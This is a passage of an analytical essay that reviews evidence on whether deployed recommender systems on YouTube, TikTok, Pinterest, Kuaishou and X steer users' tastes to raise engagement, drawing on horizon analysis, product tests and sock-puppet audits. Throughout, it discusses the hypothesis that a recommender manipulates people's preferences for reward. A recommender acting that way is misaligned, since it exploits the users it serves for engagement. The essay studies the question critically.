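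But a much quicker shift could be worthwhile. If ten videos were enough to give someone an appetite for a new kind of video, a shift with c equal to d would produce a net gain after 20 videos, and plenty of people watch 20 short videos in a sitting. So a lot depends on k, and only experiments on people, such as the one that researchers ran on X, can show how quickly real tastes change. There is slightly more evidence about c. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), by Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues at Pinterest, an app for collecting images and ideas, mentions past experiments in which deliberately making recommendations more diverse reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. This suggests that engagement falls slightly but measurably when recommendations depart from what people already like, although diversifying a feed is not the same as steering a user.

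### Drift without a plan

So far, changing the user has reduced engagement at first. But the videos that change someone's taste may also be the ones they are most likely to watch today. Then c is negative, and even a recommender that looks only one video ahead will show them.

Suppose a football fan finishes 50% of ordinary match highlights and 60% of clips about refereeing blunders. A myopic recommender shows her the blunders. After a month, she finishes 75% of the blunder clips and has lost patience with ordinary highlights. A recommender that maximised engagement over a year would have shown her the same clips.

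Her preferences have shifted toward a taste that yields more engagement, but the later gain played no part in the recommender's choices. It would have shown her the blunders even if her tastes had been fixed, because 60% is more than 50%. Of the four claims in Russell's prediction, the only one that fails here is that the change happens because it raises the recommender's reward. This is reallyeli's mundane explanation with a real change in the viewer added. If c is exactly zero, neither kind of video has an advantage for a myopic recommender, so chance or some small quirk of the model will decide which it shows.

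Content that changes a user can also reduce their later engagement. The table shows which recommenders gain from showing such content, depending on how it affects engagement now and later.

| | Engagement later rises | Engagement later falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement now falls** | Only those with a long enough horizon | None |
| **Engagement now rises** | All, including myopic ones | Only those with a short horizon |

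The videos in the bottom right corner are ones that people can't resist today but are sick of by next month. A longer horizon protects users from these videos, so it has benefits as well as dangers.

Engineers who build recommenders with longer horizons often argue that models maximising only the immediate response can end up recommending repetitive and narrow content. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument while promoting an alternative, but when the researchers tested their alternative against such a model, they found no change in the diversity of recommendations. Either the short-sighted model had not narrowed the feed much, or looking a few videos further ahead didn't undo the narrowing.

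A short horizon removes a recommender's incentive to cause preference shifts that lower engagement at first, but it does not prevent shifts that raise engagement from the first video. The reply that deployed recommenders are too myopic to behave as Russell predicted therefore applies only to the first kind of shift.

### How far ahead YouTube and Facebook looked

The year before Russell's book appeared, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) reported live experiments on YouTube with a recommender trained by REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a choice more likely if high total rewards tend to follow it. The recommender chose from millions of videos and learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown.

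*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the system's horizon as 4 to 10 hours. Someone who watches 50 videos a day would see at most 50 in that time, whereas the month-long shift in the worked example needs 3,000. The system also had limited control over the page, because it was one of several that nominated candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the combined list.

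The final version raised watch time by 0.85%, but this doesn't show that looking ahead helped. As Rawat explains, the improvement came from adjusting the training for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. The researchers never compared different discount factors. An earlier adjustment, for bias in the logs, nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the historically top ranks. An auditor might well have noticed more unfamiliar videos in the feed, but they came from this statistical correction, not from the system planning ahead.

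Rawat also describes Facebook's use of reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a notification, the case that Flodorner raised on the Effective Altruism Forum. Facebook adopted the method because some of a notification's value arrives long after the decision to send it, which the previous system couldn't capture. The new policy replaced the old one for some notifications and increased activity. This deployed learner had an incentive to look ahead, but it could only send or drop a notification, which left little scope for steering anyone toward a particular taste.

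### Learning within a session

RecoMind, a more recent attempt to look beyond the next click, selects videos one at a time to maximise predicted saves over the rest of a session. Its discount factor (γ) is 0.75, so a save ten videos later counts for only 6% of a save now. Its planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ), is four recommendations. By the break-even formula, a shift with c equal to d would be worthwhile only if it took no more than two videos. Even if c were a tenth of d, the shift would have to be complete within eight.

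Training on simulated users is another obstacle, besides the horizon. Ben Ayed and colleagues did this because experimenting on real users can give them a worse service. The simulator, a model trained on 700 million sessions, predicts how a user will respond from their latest responses and a profile of their interests. The list of responses changes during a simulated session, but the profile stays fixed. The system can therefore learn that one video makes people more receptive to another, but not that a month of such videos would change their profile.

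In a live test on 40 million users, RecoMind increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81% and saves by 3.69%. The baseline simply picked the video each user was most likely to save immediately, so the gains may be smaller over a recommender that already balances several goals. Still, looking a few videos ahead seems to help a lot within a session. Ben Ayed and colleagues plan to extend the method across sessions, and results like these give companies a reason to try that too.

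A recommender that uses reinforcement learning may not look even this far ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that some deployed systems, such as OneRec, use it to align one model with another that ranks items, rather than to optimise long-term reward. Their own music recommender does optimise reward over a listening session, but they tested it only on existing data.

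### A longer horizon, one author at a time

The Chinese video company Kuaishou has documented a system that looks further ahead in calendar time. The system, described in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), models each viewer's relationship with each author separately. Each step in the learning problem runs from one interaction between the two to the next, which might come minutes or weeks later. A discount factor of 0.9 worked best in offline tests, and at that setting the system looks about ten interactions ahead, however long they take.

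The system is meant to move viewers from clicking on an author's videos to following the author and then to sending paid gifts. A shift with c equal to d would be worthwhile if it took up to six interactions, which may well be enough for a viewer to grow fond of a performer. Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to having both an incentive to change users' preferences and enough time to benefit. But each calculation covers only one viewer and one author, so the system gets no credit if a viewer's new tastes increase their engagement with other authors.

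In a test on live streams from July to October 2024, the system raised revenue by 38.64% (95% confidence interval about 13% to 60%). The increase doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since the system may just have become better at finding viewers who were already inclined to send gifts.

On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where it optimised watch time, it raised watch time by only 0.131% and weekly retention, the proportion of users who return each week, by only 0.021%. Li and colleagues say that a retention gain of this size means millions of additional active users. That seems too high, because 0.021% of a billion people is 210,000.

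In their offline simulation, a conventional ranking model got clicks on 59% of its recommendations and its sessions lasted about 2 requests, while the new system got clicks on 50% and its sessions lasted nearly 13. The new system also recommended a much wider variety of authors. Simulated users could quit at any point, so the system could gain by keeping them from leaving. A recommender that gives up clicks now for more engagement later may therefore not be engaged in user tampering. An auditor has to find out whether the later engagement comes from changed tastes or from longer visits.

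### Long-term goals in short-term rewards

Engineers can also find out which immediate actions tend to precede a user's return and reward the recommender for those actions. The recommender then needs no long horizon, because the engineers have already considered the later consequences.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied Pinterest users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks, and the researchers looked for behaviour that distinguished this group. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted a return, while skimming many items often did not. Longer sessions also preceded quicker returns, though the researchers acknowledge that these are correlations.

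They then added rewards for what the user does later in the same session, with later actions counting for less. They also penalised items that users close almost immediately after opening. In live tests, most gains in engagement and retention were between 0.1% and 0.5%.

One of the new rewards doubled the training weight of items that a Pinterest user engaged with even though they were unlike any of the user's established interests. The proportion of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. Pinterest deliberately rewarded the recommender for moving people beyond their old interests because it believed this would bring them back to Pinterest. Some of those people may have acquired a new interest, while others may have already had it but never seen it reflected there. Either way, the reward favours broader tastes, whereas Russell expected pressure toward more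 predictable ones.

Jiang and colleagues used a longer window. Their model predicts whether a user will save an item and come back to it, counting return clicks for up to a week, and the ranking score includes this prediction. In a two-month test on 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%. The recommender therefore looks up to a week ahead, but only for returns to the same item. If a recommendation made a user keener on a genre, their later clicks on other items in that genre would not count as returns.

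Jiang and colleagues explain that companies settle for such substitutes because a user may see thousands of recommendations over several days, and it's hard to tell which of them brought the user back. They describe reinforcement learning over such periods as still "highly challenging". Training with a high discount factor is possible on simpler problems. According to Rawat, Meta trained a system for bidding in advertising auctions with a discount factor of 0.9998 per minute, closer to 1 than the 0.99954 in the worked example. But that system only adjusted a couple of dozen numbers in an existing bidding formula. Selecting videos for each person from a catalogue of millions is much harder.

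### The formulas of X and TikTok

X's published code contains no sign of a long horizon. In the version that X (2026) released in May, a post's score combines predictions of actions such as liking it, replying, lingering over it and following its author, with negative weights for actions such as blocking or reporting. The score has no term for whether the user will come back tomorrow. The ranking model also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so it can't plan a sequence in which one post prepares the user for the next.

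Following an author affects later feeds, so rewarding follows indirectly takes some account of the future. PPC Land noted that the January release contained neither the values of the formula's weights nor the training data. X may choose the weights with long-term engagement in mind, and that wouldn't be visible in the code.

The evidence on TikTok is older and thinner. In 2021, The New York Times obtained an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101". As Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* recounts, the company's engineers in Beijing wrote it for non-technical employees, and a spokeswoman confirmed that it was genuine. Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* quotes the newspaper's account of the company's "ultimate goal", which was to add daily active users. TikTok pursued this through time spent and retention. The scoring formula,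 which *What Makes TikTok Tick* reproduces in simplified form, looks much more short-sighted:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The newspaper didn't define the terms, but presumably each P is a predicted probability, E is an expected viewing time and each V is the value TikTok assigned to that response. If so, the recommender scored each video by the immediate response to it, although the company wanted people to return. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document, called the system "traditional stuff". FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes his view that TikTok's advantage came from its huge amount of data and its receptive users. He also found that the document gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions, so they might have looked further ahead than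 the formula suggests. TikTok may also have changed its methods since.

The table compares the documented systems. Each gain is relative to that company's own baseline, so the sizes are not comparable.

| System | What it maximises | How far ahead it looks | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE (2018) | Watch time | 4–10 hours | Watch time +0.85% |
| RecoMind (2025) | Predicted saves | About 4 videos, within a session | Long watches +15.81% |
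| Kuaishou short videos (2025) | Watch time with each author | About 10 interactions with that author, at the best offline setting | Weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest, return to saved items (2025) | Immediate actions and a return to the item | Up to 7 days, same item only | Active users +0.1% |
| Pinterest, later engagement (2026) | Immediate actions and later engagement | End of the session | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36% |
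| X (2026) | Weighted sum of predicted actions | Immediate response | Not published |
| TikTok (2021) | Weighted sum of predicted responses | Immediate response | Not published |

None of these learners has the 60-day horizon over general engagement that the worked example requires. This supports the view that deployed recommenders have lacked the incentive to change users' tastes slowly when doing so lowers engagement at first. The support is limited because companies publish only some of what they build, and because the evidence covers only what each learner's training rewards.

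### Product tests as an outer loop

Companies choose which recommender to deploy by testing versions on random groups of users and keeping the one that does best. If they judge the versions by whether people return, this selection could restore the long horizon that the learners lack, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose a company tests two myopic versions of its recommender that differ in a few weights. One happens to show more episodic videos. Its users grow fond of serials and open the app more often to see what happens next. After two months, that group has higher retention, so the company keeps that version. Later tests start from it, and some may favour serials even more. The recommender has moved its users toward an easily satisfied preference because doing so raised engagement, although no learner optimised for later engagement and no employee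 set out to change anyone's tastes.

This argument holds only if versions differ in how they change users' tastes and those changes affect the results. The test must also last long enough to include the gain, and whatever caused the change must persist after engineers retrain and readjust the model.

The result depends heavily on how long the test runs. In the worked example, with its 30-day shift and c equal to d, a four-week test would record only losses, and the company would reject the version that changes its users. A 60-day test would break even, and a 90-day test would show an average gain per video of a third of d. But if the company looked only at the final week, a six-week test would show the full gain and none of the cost, because users would already have changed. Selection could therefore favour a costly shift sooner than the break-even formula suggests.

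Some documented tests are about this long. Pinterest's tests of later engagement ran for three to four weeks, and its test of returns to saved items ran for two months. Kuaishou's short-video test ran through November and December 2024. Tests this long could plausibly reward a preference shift that takes a few weeks, and even a much shorter test could reward one that doesn't reduce engagement at first.

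The large size of product tests also helps them detect small effects. Freitas-Groff doubted that a recommender could detect the small gain from changing people amid so much noise. This is a serious difficulty for a learner that has to connect one person's return with one video, but a product test only has to compare two averages. If 80% of users return each week and each group contains 10 million people, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.02 percentage points between the groups. A change in tastes that raised one group's return rate to 80.1% would stand out clearly, even if nobody knew why the rate had risen.

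Pinterest's home feed provides direct evidence that measuring for longer can change what a company deploys. When Wang and colleagues first penalised items that people closed within a second, the feed's overall results improved. Longer measurement then showed that retention and engagement were falling among less regular users, and that the new version was drawing activity away from other parts of the app. The team cut the threshold to half a second for these users and tested again for a month, and the trends in active users were positive for both them and more regular users. Retention therefore influenced the design of a recommender whose rewards extended only to the end of a session. However, the episode doesn't show selection for changed tastes. More likely, the original penalty was a poor guide to which items less regular users disliked.

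Selection can also act on the weights in a scoring formula. Pinterest sets the weight of each prediction with an automatic search outside the ranking model. Li and colleagues mention earlier work on a short-video recommender that used reinforcement learning to set such weights based on long-term rewards. If X and TikTok also tune their weights by retention, formulas that contain only immediate responses could still reflect a longer horizon. The TikTok document makes this plausible, since it pairs such a formula with the goal of bringing people back, but the published accounts don't explain how TikTok chose the weights.

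Several things suggest that the outer loop is weak. In Krueger and colleagues' unit test, selection produced the unwanted behaviour most often when many learners competed and replacements were frequent. A company that runs tests of a month or two can fit only 6 to 12 successive rounds into a year, though it may run many tests side by side. Engineers also have easier ways to improve retention, such as removing videos that annoy people, and these improvements compete with any effect from changed tastes. Reported gains in retention or active users are mostly around 0.1% or less. Ten successive gains of 0.1% would add up to only about 1%, and changed tastes might account for none of it.

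The weakest point is the assumption that versions of a recommender differ in their effects on users' tastes. The tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou recorded how people responded to the feeds they got, but didn't show both groups the same recommendations afterwards. A version that changed users' tastes would therefore have produced the same kind of result as one that served their existing tastes better.

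## Read a sock-puppet audit

Only a company can run a product test, because only the company can give two groups of users different recommenders. In a sock-puppet audit, outside researchers instead control the account's behaviour. Small choices in how they do this affect the result. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, give audit methods as one reason why earlier audits of YouTube contradict one another.

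### The five steps of an audit

Researchers seed an account with an interest, script its reactions, record its feed, classify the items and compare the results over time. Their choices at each step can create the appearance of drift or hide real drift.

Seeding gives the recommender an interest to personalise the feed around, usually by having the account search for a subject and watch some videos about it. If the seeding is too weak, the recommender never detects the interest, and the audit can't show how it would respond. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos got no meaningful political personalisation. Yan and Wu then had the accounts search for well-known partisan channels and watch 50 videos a day for three days. Even so, only 17 of 20 passed a check that their feeds leaned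 the intended way. Dropping the other three makes sense in a study of comments, but in a study of drift it could remove the accounts whose feeds had moved away from the seed. Very strong seeding also hides drift, because a feed that starts out 80% on topic has little room to rise.

On YouTube, auditors also choose the video where an account starts following recommendations. Chandio and colleagues trained accounts on either fringe or mainstream videos, then started each type of account from either a fringe or a mainstream video. The starting video affected the recommendations far more than the training did, because YouTube's suggestions depended heavily on what the account had just watched. An account that starts from an unusually extreme video may therefore appear to drift toward moderation because that video's influence wears off.

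The script matters because the recommender learns from each reaction. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave several TikTok accounts the same history of watching cooking videos, then deliberately varied how they reacted to more of them. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) also varied reactions on purpose, using accounts that searched for mental-health content and then differed only in how long they watched it. But auditors can also send signals by accident. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) found earlier designs in which accounts watched videos matching their assigned interest for less time than other videos, which suggests a lack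 of interest.

A platform may not register some of a sock puppet's reactions. Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for their accounts' data after the audit. The viewing histories almost exactly matched what the accounts had done, but the data for most accounts had no record of the likes and follows they had made through the website.

Audit results also depend on where researchers record recommendations. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had accounts watch 40 videos on one topic. More of the topic then appeared on their homepages, though it never made up more than half of the recommendations. The suggestions beside each video changed much less, so someone who recorded only those would have found little personalisation. Recording can also change the feed, because an account has to scroll past one TikTok video to see the next, and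 TikTok treats a quick scroll as a reaction. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this by requesting upcoming videos directly from TikTok's servers without reporting whether the account had watched them.

The measure chosen at the classification step can determine what an audit finds. Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in the United States with accounts in other countries. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, most of the foreign feeds were about ten times less similar to the American feeds than the American feeds were to each other. A looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, put similarity at about 65% between those foreign feeds and the American ones, and at 80–90% among the American feeds.

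Comparisons over time need a control account, because identical accounts get different feeds. Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts side by side with the same script, and the hashtags on the videos in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. The result also depends on when researchers start measuring. A new account's feed becomes personalised within hours or days, so almost any account will seem to drift toward its scripted interest if they start immediately. If they start a week later, the same feed may look stable.

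### What happened on TikTok

Pecher and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Mosnar's, chose four divisive topics with two sides each: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics. Cooking served as a neutral comparison. The 68 accounts used TikTok's website through American internet addresses, 64 in September 2025 and the last four in January 2026. After a day of seeding and a day's wait, each account spent up to about an hour a day on the For You feed, for 15 days in the large groups and 9 in the small one.

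The accounts encountered over 80,000 different videos, too many for people to label. The language model GPT-4.1 therefore judged each one from its description, on-screen text and a transcript. On a test set labelled by hand, it got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90% of the time. Pecher and colleagues used its labels to measure three kinds of drift:

- **Preference-aligned drift** is a change in the share of the feed that matches any of the account's interests.
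- **Polarisation-topic drift** is a change in the balance between the divisive topic and cooking.
- **Polarisation-stance drift** is a change in the balance between the two sides of the divisive topic.

Half of the September accounts watched 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on a divisive topic during seeding. Matching content soon rose to about 70% of their feeds, and nearly all of it was about cooking. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) estimates that TikTok draws on a user's known interests for only 30–50% of the first thousand videos. The audit's figure may be higher because its scripts liked and bookmarked every match, which few people would do. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the divisive topic, with hardly any effect.

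The other 32 September accounts were seeded only with a divisive topic, but they still watched and liked any cooking videos that turned up. There were eight accounts per topic:

| Seeded topic | Videos on that topic in 15 days | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over and the topic almost never appeared |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few at first, then mostly cooking by the end |
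| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first, but cooking led after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Held steady, with cooking at about a quarter of the feed |

An appendix to the paper gives lower counts, such as 3,010 for US politics, without explaining the difference, but the order of the topics is the same. Small counts are also sensitive to labelling errors. If GPT-4.1 had mistaken 1% of 10,000 unrelated videos for vaccine videos, it would have added 100 to the vaccine count, nearly as many as the total it found.

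Pecher and colleagues found that accounts favouring one side of US politics got mostly that side throughout, with no drift in the balance. To test whether TikTok itself leaned one way, they had the last four accounts watch and like 25 videos from each side. These feeds leaned left, and most of the tilt was there from the start. On a scale from −1 (all political videos left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), they went from about −0.7 to −0.8, which means the left-leaning share of political videos rose from about 85% to about 90%.

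Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may explain some of this. The script may also have contributed. An account that likes every political video will give 85 likes to the left and 15 to the right if that is what its feed contains. A recommender that learns from likes will then treat the account as a left-leaning user's, even though the script applies the same rule to both sides. This feedback loop could turn a small imbalance in the supply of videos into a larger one in the feed.

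Pecher and colleagues list several other limitations. TikTok may treat new accounts differently, for example by showing them more varied content while it learns what they like. The audit covered one country and a short period. They tested the classifier on videos found by searching, which may be easier to label than those in a real feed. They used only one neutral topic, which turned out to be very popular, and only one strong combination of signals: watching to the end, liking and bookmarking. If the website failed to register likes, as in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues, TikTok may have been responding mostly to watch time.

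### What happened on YouTube

The YouTube audit was far larger but followed each simulated user for a much shorter time. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated browsers, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. The browsers watched 30 seconds of each video, then recorded the YouTube homepage and followed a trail of up to 20 "up next" recommendations from a randomly chosen video, as if autoplay were on. They weren't logged in, so YouTube recognised them by their cookies. Chandio and colleagues found that auditors can save money by using cookies and watching only part of each video.

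To place videos on a political scale, Haroon and colleagues looked at who shared them on Twitter. They counted how many prominent left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts the sharers followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

A video whose sharers follow 18 right-wing accounts and 2 left-wing ones has a slant of 0.8. The formula measures how one-sided a video's audience is, which isn't quite the same as how extreme the video is. A senator's dull speech could score as high as a rant if only one party's supporters share it.

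The homepages matched the accounts' politics. The top recommendation was a very left video for 58% of the very left accounts and a very right one for 65.5% of the very right accounts. Along the trails, the average slant went from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right accounts. The latter change is equivalent to right-wing accounts going from 88.5% to 89.5% of the prominent accounts followed by people who shared the videos. Haroon and colleagues call the changes statistically significant but too small to matter much.

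These averages cover only videos in the account's own category, which for the very right means a slant of at least 0.6. They show whether very right videos became more one-sided, but not whether the trail moved to other kinds of video. A recipe video probably wouldn't have a slant score at all, because Haroon and colleagues scored a video only if the people who shared it followed more than 12 of the prominent accounts.

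Haroon and colleagues also report that, for the very-right accounts, very-right recommendations increased by 37% along the trail, measured from the randomly chosen starting video. Very-right videos were 1.7 times as common at the first recommendation as among the starting videos, but only about 1.37 times as common at the twentieth. Most of the apparent drift was therefore a jump at the first recommendation, when YouTube responded to the account's history, and that jump had partly faded by the twentieth.

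The clearest sign of a pull toward worse material was the rise in recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. None of the accounts had trained on these channels, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one of them. A low rate is enough to produce that 36%, because if each of 20 videos has a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, about a third of trails will include one.

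The 2022 preprint of the same audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, reached a stronger conclusion. It reported that average slant moved from −0.80 to −0.86 and from 0.78 to 0.83, and described the recommendations as increasingly radical. The published version reports slightly smaller numbers and no meaningful increase in extremity. Either description can fit a shift of 0.05 on a two-point scale, depending on what one counts as large.

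### Trained and untrained accounts

Earlier audits of YouTube often used accounts with no viewing history. Two of them found that about 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to more extreme ones. Haroon and colleagues argue that such audits probably underestimate the problem, because YouTube uses viewing history to personalise its recommendations. Training an account starts the feedback loop that a real user would experience. Because the script makes no choices of its own after training, researchers can attribute later changes to YouTube.

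In the preprint, Haroon and colleagues checked how much training matters by comparing the slant of recommendations for the most right-wing accounts with that for centrist ones. The largest gap between the two distributions was about 21 percentage points on the homepage. On autoplay trails, it was 23 points when each account started from a video matching its politics, but only 6 when both kinds of account started from a centrist video. So training had a large effect on the homepage and a much smaller one on autoplay, which fits what Chandio and colleagues found about starting videos. An audit with untrained accounts would miss a lot on homepages, but may miss less on autoplay than Haroon and colleagues suggest.

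### Why the two audits point different ways

The researchers in these audits gave their accounts different opportunities to drift, so the findings may not be as contradictory as they sound in summaries. TikTok moved accounts away from conspiracy theories and toward recipes, while YouTube led accounts to more conspiracy channels the longer they watched.

| | TikTok (Pecher and colleagues) | YouTube (Haroon and colleagues) |
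|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Like matching videos, skip the rest | Play every recommended video |
| Rival interest | Cooking, except in the last four accounts | None |
| Time covered | 9 or 15 days of use | A homepage and 20 videos in a row |
| One-sided accounts | Mostly their own side, no drift | Mostly their own side on the homepage, tiny drift along the trail |
| Accounts fed both sides | Feeds leaned left | Homepages leaned right |

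Both teams asked the same question about partisan accounts and got nearly the same answer. A recommender that learns an account's politics keeps recommending content that matches them, and that content becomes hardly any more extreme. The teams disagree mostly about other content. The TikTok accounts could leave a topic by skipping its videos, and they already had another interest. The YouTube accounts watched whatever came next, so any conspiracy video YouTube recommended became part of their history and could lead to others.

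The accounts fed both sides do lean in opposite directions. Haroon and colleagues trained just over thirty browsers on 40% very left, 20% centrist and 40% very right videos, and their homepages leaned heavily to the right. The conflicting results may reflect differences between the platforms, or between the news in 2022 and in January 2026. Even on YouTube the direction is uncertain. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports that other researchers found a pull toward the centre, which was stronger for far-right accounts than for far-left ones. Findings about direction may also go out of date quickly. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated older TikTok audits after about three years, watching had replaced following as the strongest influence on the feed.

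### The system's response to a fixed taste

Neither platform could have manipulated these accounts in Russell's sense, because a scripted account has no preferences to change. Where a person has tastes, the auditor has put a rule that stays the same from the first day to the last:

recommendations → fixed rule → reactions → later recommendations

An audit therefore measures how the system responds to a fixed taste. Any change in the feed must come from the recommender, the supply of videos or the growing record of the account's reactions.

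An audit can still reveal whether a recommender shows users the content it would need to manipulate their preferences. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained gave partisans a long run of posts from the opposing side before returning to posts from their own. The political accounts on TikTok saw only occasional videos from the other side. When matching videos fell to about 20% of the feed around the third and sixth days, most of their replacements were unrelated to politics, probably because TikTok was exploring other interests. This is modest evidence that TikTok doesn't use the simulated recommender's strategy, at least on accounts like these over two weeks.

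Finding the exposure would not rule out reallyeli's mundane explanation. Failing to find it isn't decisive either, because a fixed script can stop a gradual process at its first step. Suppose that 5 of every 100 videos in a feed are mildly conspiratorial. A curious person watches one and gets a few more the next week, when she is willing to watch two or three. The script skips all five, so the recommender stops showing such videos. The audit would record a feed moving toward the mainstream, even though the same recommender was leading a real user toward conspiratorial videos.

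A script that accepts every recommendation has the opposite fault. The YouTube browsers kept following recommendations to the end of each trail, including videos that most people would have turned off. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and that they had no data on attitudes. Bots that replay real people's viewing histories, such as those in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), reduce the problem of unrealistic viewing.

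### Does the cooking result refute the prediction?

The cooking result counts against a general pull toward extremes. These accounts had shown an interest in conspiracy theories and anti-vaccine videos, among other things, but over two weeks TikTok mostly recommended recipes to them. If extreme tastes were always the most profitable to cultivate, and TikTok's recommender had learned this, we would expect it to have recommended more conspiracy and anti-vaccine videos instead.

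An easily satisfied preference need not be extreme. A taste for cooking videos is a plausible example, because new recipes appear constantly, they are much alike, and few viewers object to them on political grounds. A recommender that steered people toward easily satisfied tastes might well fill their feeds with cooking videos.

That doesn't make the result evidence for manipulation, because at least three ordinary explanations fit it equally well.

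One possible explanation is popularity. Pecher and colleagues added up the figures for the most common hashtags on each topic and got about 178 million for cooking, 31 million for US politics, 22 million for vaccines, 1.2 million for climate change and 0.6 million for flat earth. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed of an account that had shown no interests, compared with 1.5% each for fitness and sports betting. Cooking videos would therefore have reached all the accounts early on, and each one earned a like. But popularity can't fully explain the results, because vaccine hashtags were nearly as popular as political ones, yet politics filled the feeds and vaccines disappeared from them. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, sports betting also reached 44.5% of a feed, the same share as cooking, when it was the account's only interest.

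Moderation is another possibility. TikTok blocks some searches about climate change, so Pecher and colleagues could seed accounts only with searches that worked. Anti-vaccine accounts received an average of just two videos about vaccines in 15 days, as one would expect if the platform were suppressing misinformation. Yet accounts posing as flat-earth believers received far more videos on the subject than accounts posing as users who wanted to see it debunked, which is the opposite of what a policy against misinformation should produce.

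The script may be the simplest explanation. The September accounts liked every cooking video, but on a divisive topic they liked only videos from their own side. Suppose TikTok showed an account ten cooking videos and ten vaccine videos, five from each side. The account would like all ten cooking videos but only five of the vaccine videos. Even a myopic recommender that had never changed anyone's tastes would then favour cooking. The accounts were just as selective about US politics, yet that topic held its place, so the script and the supply of videos probably both contributed.

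Pecher and colleagues could have tested this explanation with a group of accounts that skipped cooking videos. If vaccine videos had disappeared from those feeds too, the script's bias towards recipes couldn't have been the reason.

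## Read browsing logs and counterfactual comparisons

A sock puppet follows a script, so its preferences can't change. A long record of a real person's viewing could contain a preference shift, but researchers can't control what makes the viewing change. If a woman starts watching chess videos, YouTube may have changed her tastes, a friend may have taught her the game or, as Luo and colleagues think happened with celebrity videos, the recommender may have discovered an interest she already had.

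### Four years of YouTube viewing

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. The researchers sorted 974 political channels into far left, left, centre, right, far right and "anti-woke", a label for channels that mainly oppose progressive social movements. For each month, they grouped everyone who had watched at least a minute of these channels into communities by what they mostly watched.

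Most people stayed in the same community from one month to the next. About 4% of the right-wing community moved to the far right the next month, compared with 2% of the anti-woke community, 1% of the centre and almost nobody on the left. Overall, people who switched were more likely to move left than right.

Small monthly rates can add up over a year. If every anti-woke viewer had a 2% chance of moving to the far right each month, about 22% would do so at least once in a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some people are much more likely to switch than others and the same few may go back and forth. The far-right community also shrank slightly after late 2016, so it was losing people at least as fast as it gained them.

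Members of the far-right and anti-woke communities watched up to almost twice as much per month as members of the left, centre and right. If at least some of that difference comes from the taste itself, and not just from the kind of person who has it, a recommender would gain from spreading either taste. Anti-woke channels' share of all viewing time grew from 0.31% in 2016 to 1.02% in 2019. But an increase in the number of these videos or a change in national politics could also explain the growth, and the far-right audience didn't grow even though its members were just as engaged.

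Hosseinmardi and colleagues then looked for signs of the recommender's influence. Only 36% of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, while 41% came after a visit to another website. Members of the far-right community were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right news elsewhere. Far-right videos did not become more common as a viewing session went on, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, and a taste that takes weeks to form wouldn't appear within a session.

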